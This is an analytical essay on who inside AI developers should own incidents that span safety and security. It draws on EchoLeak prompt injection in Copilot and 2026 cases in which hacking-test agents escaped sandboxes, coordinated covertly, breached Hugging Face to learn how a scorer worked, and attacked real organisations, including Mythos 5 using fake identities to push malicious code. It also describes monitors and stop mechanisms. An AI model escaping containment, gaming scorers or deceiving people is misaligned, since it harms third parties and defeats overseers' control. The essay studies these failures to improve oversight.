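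Aim named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates security flaws in the company's products. Goldman (2025) reports in the Fortune article *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April but found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full repair to May. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June, and Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers.

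Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw, which he considered very long for one of this kind. He said this was partly because it took time to involve the right Microsoft teams and explain the problem to them. This suggests that unclear responsibility delayed the repair, but Gruss is an outsider and Goldman's article doesn't identify the teams. The further problems would also have taken time to fix however well the teams worked together.

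Gruss also blamed the delay on the flaw's novelty, and Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection taking data from a product in real use. But in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) saw it as an extended version of attacks that had already appeared in a dozen products. If he is right, novelty explains less of the delay than Gruss suggests.

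### How companies classify prompt injection

Microsoft classified EchoLeak as an information disclosure vulnerability, a long-established kind of security flaw. In August 2025, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, listed the underlying weakness as command injection, which means tricking a program into running an attacker's commands. The record at GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, now lists the broader category of injection. It also shows that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Microsoft judged that the flaw could affect systems beyond the vulnerable one and let an attacker alter some data, but the US database's rating ruled out both.

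These are all security labels, and there is a good case for them. Reddy and Gujral matched each step of the attack to existing security controls, such as giving a program no more access than it needs and keeping proper logs. Stronger controls could have prevented the leak even if the model had followed the instructions in the email.

But the labels don't explain why the model followed a stranger's instructions. Gruss argued that a lasting solution requires agents that can separate trusted instructions from untrusted material. Reddy and Gujral suggest marking text from outside the company and training or instructing the model not to act on it, though they accept that it might then ignore something relevant. Safety staff should be involved in that choice, because a hospital assistant that gives too little weight to outside email might leave a laboratory's warning out of a summary.

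Other developers divide the work differently. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a safety *bug bounty*, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, alongside its existing security one. The safety bounty covers prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent. At Microsoft, a similar report goes to the security response centre. Microsoft (2023) added AI categories to its guide for rating security flaws, including "inference manipulation", which covers attacks that change a model's response without changing the model.

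OpenAI's safety and security teams both sort reports and can pass them to each other, so a researcher who picks the wrong programme may lose little. Some reports, though, don't clearly belong to any programme. OpenAI's new programme excludes jailbreaks, although the company sometimes runs private programmes for particular harms. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google's AI programme also excludes jailbreaks, along with alignment issues, but Google encourages researchers to report them anyway.

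OpenAI accepts a report of prompt injection only if the attack works at least half the time. This saves staff from chasing results that nobody can repeat, but a less reliable attack can still be dangerous. If an attack works one time in ten and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 emails succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

An attacker with 20 addresses at a company would therefore probably get in using a method too unreliable to qualify for a reward.

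### Definitions of AI safety and AI security

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent, as most high-hazard industries do. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. AI security is the system's ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

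A message sent over a noisy line illustrates the difference between safety and security. The sender can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, so that the recipient notices if noise has garbled it. But someone who alters the message on purpose can calculate a new checksum to match, so protecting against deliberate changes requires a secret key. Solving the safety problem may therefore do nothing about the security problem.

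Lin and colleagues classify prompt injection as a security breach. But they also say that a flaw in a model's alignment can make it too trusting, and they count that flaw as a safety problem that makes the breach easier. Their definitions therefore put part of the same email attack under security and part under safety.

Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security mainly by the direction of the harm. Safety protects a system's surroundings, and security protects the system. They use this distinction to explain a dispute over jailbreaks. Critics said that a jailbroken model's advice on building a bomb was too naive to be dangerous, so the jailbreak hardly mattered. From a security point of view, the jailbreak was a failure regardless of the quality of the advice, because an attacker had broken a safeguard. The critics' argument depended on what models could do in 2024, and Qi and colleagues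 expected the potential harm to grow as models improved.

Gekker and colleagues use "AI security" more broadly, to include protecting weights, assessing whether models make cyberattacks more likely, and using security techniques to contain agents that may be malicious. Their definition would cover an agent that breaks into another company while pursuing its task. Lin and colleagues would call the break-in a safety failure, since nobody intended an attack. Under Qi and colleagues' distinction, it would be a safety failure for the developer and a security failure for the other company. If two departments took their remits from different papers, both could claim the incident, or neither might handle it.

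Research funding has also separated safety from security. Qi and colleagues note that an American government programme for research on safe learning systems explicitly excluded work on securing them against adversaries.

Lin and colleagues want a clearer boundary so that researchers and funders can choose suitable methods. That makes sense for research, where people can decide in advance which threat to study, but it is less useful to someone responding to an alarm. That person would do better to follow WENRA's advice to nuclear operators and assume neither an accident nor an attack at first. Intent can be hard to classify even afterwards. Qi and colleagues cite Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot, and casual users who provoke a system out of curiosity or for amusement.

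### Incidents outside existing response plans

Gekker and colleagues also looked at how organisations respond to incidents, and report that data leaks and privacy breaches already fit established practice. But model tampering, model theft, manipulation through a model's inputs, and misalignment "fall largely outside existing frameworks", without clear ways to detect them, establish who was responsible or repair the damage. These four types cover all five ways a model can be involved in an attack, since jailbreaks and prompt injection both work through a model's inputs.

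The agenda drew on interviews and a workshop with experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked response plans third among the most cost-effective priorities. Specialists then wrote the detailed analysis partly from their own knowledge, and it doesn't count incidents that organisations handled badly. Some contributors work for companies that could profit from the recommendations. Irregular sells security testing to AI developers, and Watertight AI makes tools for monitoring agents. The agenda discloses both interests, and RAND had reviewers with no financial stake check whether the evidence supported the recommendations. The claim about response plans is therefore informed opinion, though it is consistent with the disagreements over definitions and bug bounties.

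Gekker and colleagues list actions a developer might take, such as cutting off access to a model, limiting what an agent can do or going back to an earlier version. The right choice depends on what happened. Going back helps against poisoning if the earlier version predates the tampering, but it does nothing about a stolen copy. If an agent has broken into another system, the earlier version may be prone to do the same.

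The one type of incident they consider well covered is a data leak, which several kinds of attack can cause. If criminals had used EchoLeak, a customer's compliance staff would probably have had a procedure for notifying the people whose data had leaked, but they might have had none for finding the email that caused the leak or deciding when it was safe to switch Copilot back on.

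## What the 2026 incidents at AI developers show

On 5 July 2026, OpenAI staff found signs that an intruder had administrator access to an internal service that AI agents used during cybersecurity tests. They repaired the service and restarted the tests on 7 July. Within a week, agents from those tests had broken into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets.

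Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, soon disclosed incidents of their own. In each case, agents taking a hacking test acted against unconnected third parties. The published accounts give some idea of who knew what and who could have stepped in, though the organisations involved wrote most of them.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack to choose suitable safeguards before release. To measure a model's full ability, it turns off the safeguards that normally block hacking and relies on a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to keep the program being tested separate from other systems. In July it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof.

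The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could fetch software packages through an internal service. From May onward, agents misused this service to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work alone. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew | What people did |
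|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | No recorded response |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | Responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
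| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found signs of an intruder with an administrator's powers, but the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or see its significance | Rebuilt the service and blocked the known weaknesses |
| 7–10 July | Reached the internet again, started a new message board and found exposed Hugging Face credentials | No recorded alert | OpenAI had restarted the tests on 7 July |
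| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an attacker and announced the breach on 16 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19–20 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | A security alert led responders to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

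Two weeks before the breach, somebody at OpenAI knew that agents in a hacking test were exchanging messages and using an internal service to reach other parts of the network, but the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not know this. Security alerts prompted both investigations, so the warning seems to have been lost among the people who respond to security incidents rather than between a safety department and a security department. Vaughan's structural secrecy can also occur within a single function.

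The sighting in late May might be a better example of one team failing to pass a warning to another, but OpenAI doesn't say which team saw the activity. The division between safety and security mattered a great deal if safety researchers saw it and never told the security staff, but it explains very little if security staff saw it themselves.

OpenAI also doesn't explain the advice of 27 June. The on-call staff may have been reassured when they found that the scanning came from the company's own test, since hacking is expected in a hacking test. A specialist in model behaviour might have worried more about why agents that were supposed to work alone were exchanging messages. This is a guess, because the report includes essentially none of the employees' reasoning, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. Readers can't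 tell whether the staff lacked information, expertise or the authority to stop the run.

On 5 and 6 July, responders blocked one weakness, removed a shared password and rebuilt the service. These repairs would have made sense against an outsider who had used that weakness, but the agents still had tasks they couldn't solve and a service they could misuse. They reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

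OpenAI and Hugging Face then investigated the same attack separately. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. When they contacted Hugging Face, it said it had already replaced two of the credentials and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Either company could probably have made the connection sooner if it had seen the other's records.

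In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In a blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company writes that they "should have" done so, and that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early signs of misalignment contributed to the incident. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate its own failings, so this is good evidence that its response was inadequate, but weaker evidence about which part of the organisation was at fault.

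### From security incident to misalignment

OpenAI (2026) first announced its part in the breach on 21 July, under the heading "Security". *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page OpenAI has since updated, explains that the company initially saw the breach primarily as a security issue because it compromised a platform. OpenAI later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

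According to the technical report, such behaviour can take forms that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". OpenAI adds that responding may require specialists in alignment, safety, security and the later stages of training. It has since begun to centralise its response and to specify who can stop a run.

Some of the agents' behaviour would be hard for a security team to recognise as an incident. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity* reports that by 25 September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties about harmful or unexpected activity. The activity included what OpenAI calls "agent spam", such as using public wiki pages as message boards, which leaves the wiki's editors with pages to clean up but involves no break-in.

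On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The model was making up and carrying out example tasks on random webpages at the time. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. No system was compromised, but a company's compliance staff need to know when its software gives false information to the police.

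### What the outside investigators examined

OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the agents' behaviour, and they spent six days there. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

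The investigators concluded that the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to have done so mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored their work. The agents could already produce the hidden codes by cheating, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. They were looking for a way around this check, which OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not make.

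This is detailed evidence about the models, but the investigators did not examine OpenAI's organisation. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for change. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Nobody outside the company has therefore publicly checked its account of who knew about the message board in May and June.

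The investigation also had limits within its remit. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, though they considered the agents often unreliable. OpenAI paid them no fee but gave them free use of its models, a benefit they valued at roughly $400,000. It could also redact non-public information. The investigators say they stand by their conclusions, but admit that worries about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

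### The monitors that were not running

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read the reasoning a model writes as it works and flag signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of its large training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not the evaluations that led to agents breaching Hugging Face. OpenAI estimated in August that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

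A later replay of the recorded activity through the expanded system suggests that the monitors would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that the company ran the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent check.

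The replay was an easier test than a new incident would be. OpenAI had improved its detection of the kinds of behaviour involved after the breach, so the replay partly tested the monitors on a case OpenAI had already learned from. The result also depends on which step counts as the start of the escape. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, more than three days before the breach, so the replay probably counts a later step as the escape.

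Responders received an alert on 27 June and traced it to the right test, yet the run continued. If the new monitors had raised another alert in July and the on-call staff had given the same advice, the extra 30 hours would have made no difference.

A real escape in September offers better evidence that the response has improved. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. According to Diario TI, OpenAI then paused this type of training for its most advanced models while it strengthened containment. This is only one case, and it came two months after a very public failure, when staff were probably more alert than usual.

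### Anthropic and Irregular

After OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. It reports that in six of these runs, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of a total of three outside organisations.

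All six runs used test environments from Irregular, the security company that helped write the research agenda on AI security described earlier. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company noticed until July, although the earliest incidents happened in April.

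The open connection resembles the consultant's line at Davis-Besse, because each company could assume that the other had dealt with it. But Anthropic doesn't explain what each company understood, so the public can't tell whether they never agreed who would close the connection or whether someone failed to close it as agreed. Either way, checking the connection before the tests would have exposed the mistake.

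The models responded differently from one another to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the test's fictional target, and it continued after recognizing in its reasoning that the company's systems were real. Mythos 5 again concluded that everything was simulated and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal test model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic hopes this means newer models behave better, but it rightly warns against concluding much from three isolated incidents.

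Anthropic acted quickly once it began its review on 23 July. It stopped its cybersecurity tests that day and identified all three incidents the next. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations, except one that it had not managed to reach by the time it published. The two it reached had not detected the intrusions, so the problem might have continued for much longer if OpenAI had not disclosed its own.

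Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure, a mistake in running its tests, than to an alignment failure in the models. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. OpenAI similarly first identified a security problem and later recognised misalignment.

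In April, Anthropic's security team led a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, and the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But Anthropic admits in the later post that its work on containing and monitoring agents had overlooked evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments. It has since asked outside testers to follow common rules.

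Meta and Google also had cases that involved Irregular. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari groups Meta's case, which involved its Muse Spark model, with other incidents that exposed weaknesses in test environments and access controls. When several developers use the same tester, a mistake in its environments can affect all of them, and reorganising one developer's departments won't fix it for the others.

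### A test with the internet left on deliberately

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately connected its test to the internet, as was its standard practice at the time, and had the developers' cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

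In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project on GitHub. The project's maintainer rejected it. The model then created accounts under false identities to vouch for the code, but the maintainer refused again and the run timed out. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) places the episode between 25 and 28 July.

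The institute's security team noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), staff then reviewed 122 runs by several companies' models and found 19 unauthorised actions across 10 runs. Mythos 5 had taken 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the other two. The institute accepted that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour and said it had found no evidence of real-world harm.

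Security staff caught the activity within days, but only after the agents had approached strangers. The test's designers had accepted the risk of giving the agents internet access without a reliable way to stop one that went beyond its task. The institute published a report on 4 August and no longer provides internet access as standard.

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, four days before the episode began, which gave any tester reason to reconsider internet access. Anthropic stopped its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July but did not publish its three incidents until 30 July. An earlier public notice from Anthropic might also have helped.

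### Competing explanations

| Test | Internet access | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed, but agents got around the controls | Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July |
| Anthropic and Irregular | Open by mistake | Anthropic found the incidents on 23–24 July, about three months after the earliest one |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open on purpose | The institute's security team noticed on 28 July, within days |

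Weak containment contributed to all three cases. Closing the connection would have prevented the incidents at Anthropic and the institute. OpenAI's case was harder to prevent because its agents exploited previously unknown flaws, but more independent barriers might have held. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that some experts blamed the Hugging Face breach on a badly built test environment. It argues that playing down the breach as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue misses the point.

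The two views are compatible, since containment determines whether an agent can get out and training influences what it does then. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as one that some model had solved:

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

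That is strong evidence that agents turned to the message board when they were stuck. OpenAI also found that in one of the training runs for its research model, the model increasingly probed its surroundings in forbidden ways and sometimes earned rewards for doing so.

To test the effect of training directly, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulations that drew on the incidents at OpenAI and the institute, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. The same model without the extra training misbehaved less. This comparison isolates the effect of training better than any incident can, but another AI model generated the results of every action, so the tested model never acted on a real network.

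Replays of the GitHub episode are further evidence that models differ. From one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so 0% to 13% of the time, according to Kumari. Infobae reports that warning Mythos 5 about harm to real people before the attack reduced that rate to 13%. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped in only 2% of replays, or 5% when Anthropic inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. Someone who intervenes late therefore can't rely on persuading the model and needs a way to shut it down.

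Training explains why agents attacked, and haste might explain why people let a test continue after an alert. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding a serious compromise, and Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* describes an essay by David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency. He argues that OpenAI fixes problems only after they emerge and should learn from nuclear engineering and aviation.

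The evidence for haste is still mostly circumstantial. Investigators of the 737 MAX had internal minutes, but nobody has published similar records of OpenAI's decision to restart. Both developers have also slowed down at times. Anthropic froze changes to its main set of training tasks for about a month in April, before any of these incidents became public.

In an earlier post, *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, Mowshowitz called the lack of human monitoring a failure of supervision, in addition to the misalignment and the weak infrastructure. Divided ownership is one possible reason for poor supervision. It fits Anthropic's case best, since neither Anthropic nor Irregular made sure the connection was closed. It explains little about the institute's case, because the institute chose to open the connection itself.

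At OpenAI, divided ownership probably contributed, but it is hard to say how much. The company plans to name the teams that must respond and to clarify who can stop a run, which suggests that neither was clear before. But on 27 June the responders apparently had the important facts and judged that the run could continue. A combined safety and security team might have made the same judgement unless somebody in it understood what the agents' messages meant. The case also doesn't show whether the on-call staff lacked independence, because it is unclear whether they could have stopped the test over the objections of the researchers running it.

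OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it had responded, and it does not appear to have published the results by mid-November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes new safety reviews that a model must pass between stages of development, but it does not explain the advice of 27 June.

METR's planned review of the incidents involving Anthropic's models does not appear to have come out either. On 20 October, METR published a different review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call it relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. To find out whether divided responsibility left the connection open, METR would need the correspondence between Anthropic and Irregular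 from before the tests began.

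## Who should own such an incident inside the developer

OpenAI has not explained why its on-call staff advised on 27 June 2026 that the hacking test could continue. A useful way to judge any plan for assigning responsibility is to ask who, under that plan, would have stopped the run that Saturday, and on what authority.

The responders already knew that agents were using an internal software service as a message board. The alert that led them there was for a *port sweep*, in which a program tries many network connections to see which respond. The responders apparently did not know that agents had gained administrator powers over the service the day before. According to OpenAI, agents used those powers to run their own commands on it until 4 July.

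### Four possible owners

The security chief has people on call at night and at weekends who are used to disconnecting a machine before they fully understand what is wrong with it. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) proposed a clear owner for the response to dangerous behaviour by AI models. They suggested a security operations centre, a team that watches a company's systems around the clock, but accepted that another team might suit some developers better. Their proposal concerns models that customers already use, not tests inside the developer.

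On 27 June, people doing this kind of work were probably already in charge, since the alert came from a security tool and on-call staff handled it. They advised letting the run continue. Making the security chief the formal owner would have changed that only if it came with a stricter rule, such as ending any test whose agents scan machines outside their sandbox. A responder could have applied that rule without knowing why the agents were scanning, because the security chief is responsible for the network.

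The head of safety or alignment can better explain why agents that were supposed to work alone began cooperating. Safety staff can also judge whether the model is likely to do it again in the next run, which nobody can learn from network records alone.

But the head of safety would have had to hear about the alert, and OpenAI doesn't say whether any alignment specialist did. The head of safety would also have needed the power to end another department's experiment. And people who review model behaviour don't always err on the side of caution. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

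The manager of the experiment would have needed no new authority to own the incident. The manager had started the test, could end it, and knew that the agents were meant to work alone. Making the manager answer for any damage would also encourage more careful preparation. Nuclear power stations make the people who run the plant responsible for safety and security for similar reasons. On 27 June, though, the manager would have had to give up results to be more cautious than the responders advised. The managers of the shuttle Columbia's last flight faced a similar conflict of interest.

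The manager also had no control outside the experiment. Agents in separate runs used the same software service, where an agent could leave a message for others to find later. Ending one run would not have removed the messages or stopped the other agents.

A joint incident command brings safety, security, research and legal staff into one temporary team. Its leader, who can come from any department, makes the decisions until the incident is over. Fire and police services use similar arrangements at large accidents. On 27 June the leader could have asked an alignment specialist what the messages meant and a security specialist how far the agents could reach, then used authority delegated by the chief executive to stop every affected run.

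A joint command's weakness is that somebody has to convene it. The responders thought they had explained the alert, so they might never have convened one. A developer that chooses this arrangement therefore needs a list of events that automatically bring in the leader, and has to let whoever is on call stop a run while the team assembles. With both in place, a joint command would have been the most likely of the four arrangements to stop the test. This judgement is based on a single incident, because nobody seems to have compared the four in practice.

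### What the published proposals leave open

Researchers appear to disagree about whether safety and security should share a structure. Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024), in *Building Trust*, recommend "distinct yet parallel structures". They argue that the work requires different skills and different people, since security problems mostly concern developers and cybersecurity experts, while safety problems may also need ethicists, policymakers and the public. They add that a security flaw is present from the start and needs a quick repair once found, whereas ideas about which answers are harmful vary between societies and change over time.

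Lin and colleagues want a clear boundary between safety and security in research, but they call for a unified framework for managing the risks, including integrated incident response and teams drawn from several disciplines.

The two groups disagree less than it seems. Sidhpurwala and colleagues place their parallel structures inside one AI risk management function, and warn that managing safety and security separately would leave some risks unnoticed. Lin and colleagues treat the two as distinct disciplines. Both groups would therefore have separate specialists under common management, but neither says who decides when the specialists disagree.

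The argument about timing is also weaker for agents than for chatbots. A company can take weeks to decide whether a chatbot's joke has become offensive, but an agent scanning a network is a safety problem the company must respond to within minutes.

O'Brien and colleagues come closest to naming an owner, but they leave the division of authority to each developer. They describe one option, the Andon cord, which Toyota introduced so that any worker on a production line could trigger a pause. Amazon gave its customer service staff a similar power to withdraw a product after complaints about defects.

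As an invented example of sharing the authority to stop a run, suppose three people, one each from safety, security and research, judge the same alert independently. Each would stop a dangerous run 60% of the time and a harmless one 5% of the time.

| Who can stop a run | Dangerous runs stopped | Harmless runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94% | 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14% |
| One named person | 60% | 5% |
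| Only all three together | 0.6³ ≈ 22% | 0.05³ ≈ 0.01% |

Real colleagues talk to each other and read the same records, so the differences would be smaller. Still, an unnecessary stop usually delays the developer and wastes some computing time, while a run that should have been stopped may harm another company. That favours letting any one colleague stop a run, as long as somebody can quickly approve restarting the harmless ones.

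### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk into *three lines of defence*. The managers who run the business own the risks they create. Specialists in risk, security and compliance set limits, give advice and monitor the managers. Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. O'Brien and colleagues point developers to a 2022 framework by Jonas Schuett, which assigns responsibilities to product teams, risk and compliance teams, internal and external reviewers, and the board.

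Under this scheme, the manager of a hacking test can't treat its dangers as the security department's problem. The auditors could also review the advice of 27 June later without judging their own work.

But safety, security and compliance staff all belong to the specialist group, and the scheme doesn't specify which of them leads when an incident concerns all three. It also doesn't specify whether a specialist can overrule a manager in an emergency. If specialists can only advise, a responder who wanted to end the run on 27 June would have had to persuade the manager first.

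AI developers also have staff who don't fit the three lines. An alignment researcher may train a model to behave well and then help assess whether it does, doing both a manager's work and a checker's. A security team may both run the company's defences and write the rules for them. A developer that adopts the three lines still has to decide who has the authority to interrupt whom.

### OpenAI's default to pause

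In August 2026 OpenAI adopted a rule for alerts from the automated monitors that read its models' reasoning. The monitoring system is meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after worrying activity is detected. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers the page.

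The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. It might well have stopped the run on 27 June, because the alert that day was accurate. The responders had found its cause, but that didn't make it false. A tired responder could easily confuse explaining an alert with disproving it, so it would be safer to write the distinction into the rule.

The rule also might not have applied, because the alert on 27 June came from a network security tool rather than a monitor reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI planned separate triggers for security signals, including unauthorised coordination between agents, which is what the responders had found. The rule gives three teams the duty to pause but doesn't name a leader, so each team could wait for another to act.

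A real alert tested these arrangements in September, when a model in training reached the internet. The monitors and the first reviewer reacted within minutes, as described earlier. But according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, staff only shut the run down about two and a half hours later, by hand. OpenAI said the run had failed to stop automatically, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

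Detection had therefore improved more than decisions about what to do next. Staff may have been confused because they expected serious cases to stop automatically, and so took a run that kept going for a minor case. The August rule required them to pause a run within half an hour unless they had established that the alert was false. This alert was real, so they should have paused the run.

OpenAI has since made it easier to carry out a decision to stop. Its *Control Room*, published in November, describes a central system that can halt any research job's output within 35 seconds. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each job has an identification number, which the software running the model checks with Control Room before producing more output. Once someone stops the job, that software refuses its requests. The stop doesn't depend on the experiment's own code, which researchers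 often change. A monitor can also stop a job without waiting for a person.

If Control Room breaks down, the models produce nothing until it works again. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this safeguard covered research on the most advanced models first, with the rest due to follow within days. OpenAI also keeps checking for models running outside the system.

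The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor decides to stop the job. On 27 June the responders decided a stop wasn't necessary, so a faster switch would have made no difference unless a monitor had used it first.

In its August report, OpenAI promised to clarify who has authority over the decisions that people still make in misalignment incidents. The report lists these as pausing or ending an activity, isolating systems, imposing other containment measures, coordinating notices to those affected, and approving a return to normal. It does not name who will have authority over each decision.

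Two bodies sit above the responders. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of safety leaders from across the company, assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees the company's practices independently of its managers. Both are suited to decisions that can wait several days, such as whether to resume a large training run, but neither would normally respond to an on-call alert on a Saturday.

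According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which the advisory group oversees, because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's most serious thresholds.

### Anthropic's automatic stop

Anthropic relies more on software for the first decision. Its changes of 31 August include a program that monitors agents during cybersecurity tests and detects when they aggressively probe their environment, try to escape from it or unexpectedly gain internet access. The program blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the agent's task and alerts a person. Anthropic uses a similar program in riskier training, adapted so that the model doesn't learn to evade it.

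A port sweep would probably count as aggressive probing. If OpenAI had used such a program on 27 June, the agent's task would have ended without anyone having to approve it. But agents that were only reading messages might have continued, and someone would still have had to decide whether to stop the whole test. Anthropic doesn't say who makes that decision.

Anthropic has shown that a security department can overrule researchers. During the security effort that began in April, the security team's work took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Some researchers moved from training models to safeguards and security, and teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their old work. But this was a planned programme that lasted for months, so it doesn't establish that a security engineer could end a colleague's test in the middle of the night.

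### Whom the safety staff answer to

A right to stop an experiment is weaker if the person who holds it depends on the people running the experiment. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice president of research and safety, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the reorganization by saying he wanted safety work integrated with the development of new models, with "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Engadget quotes him in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, which draws on a report in Wired.

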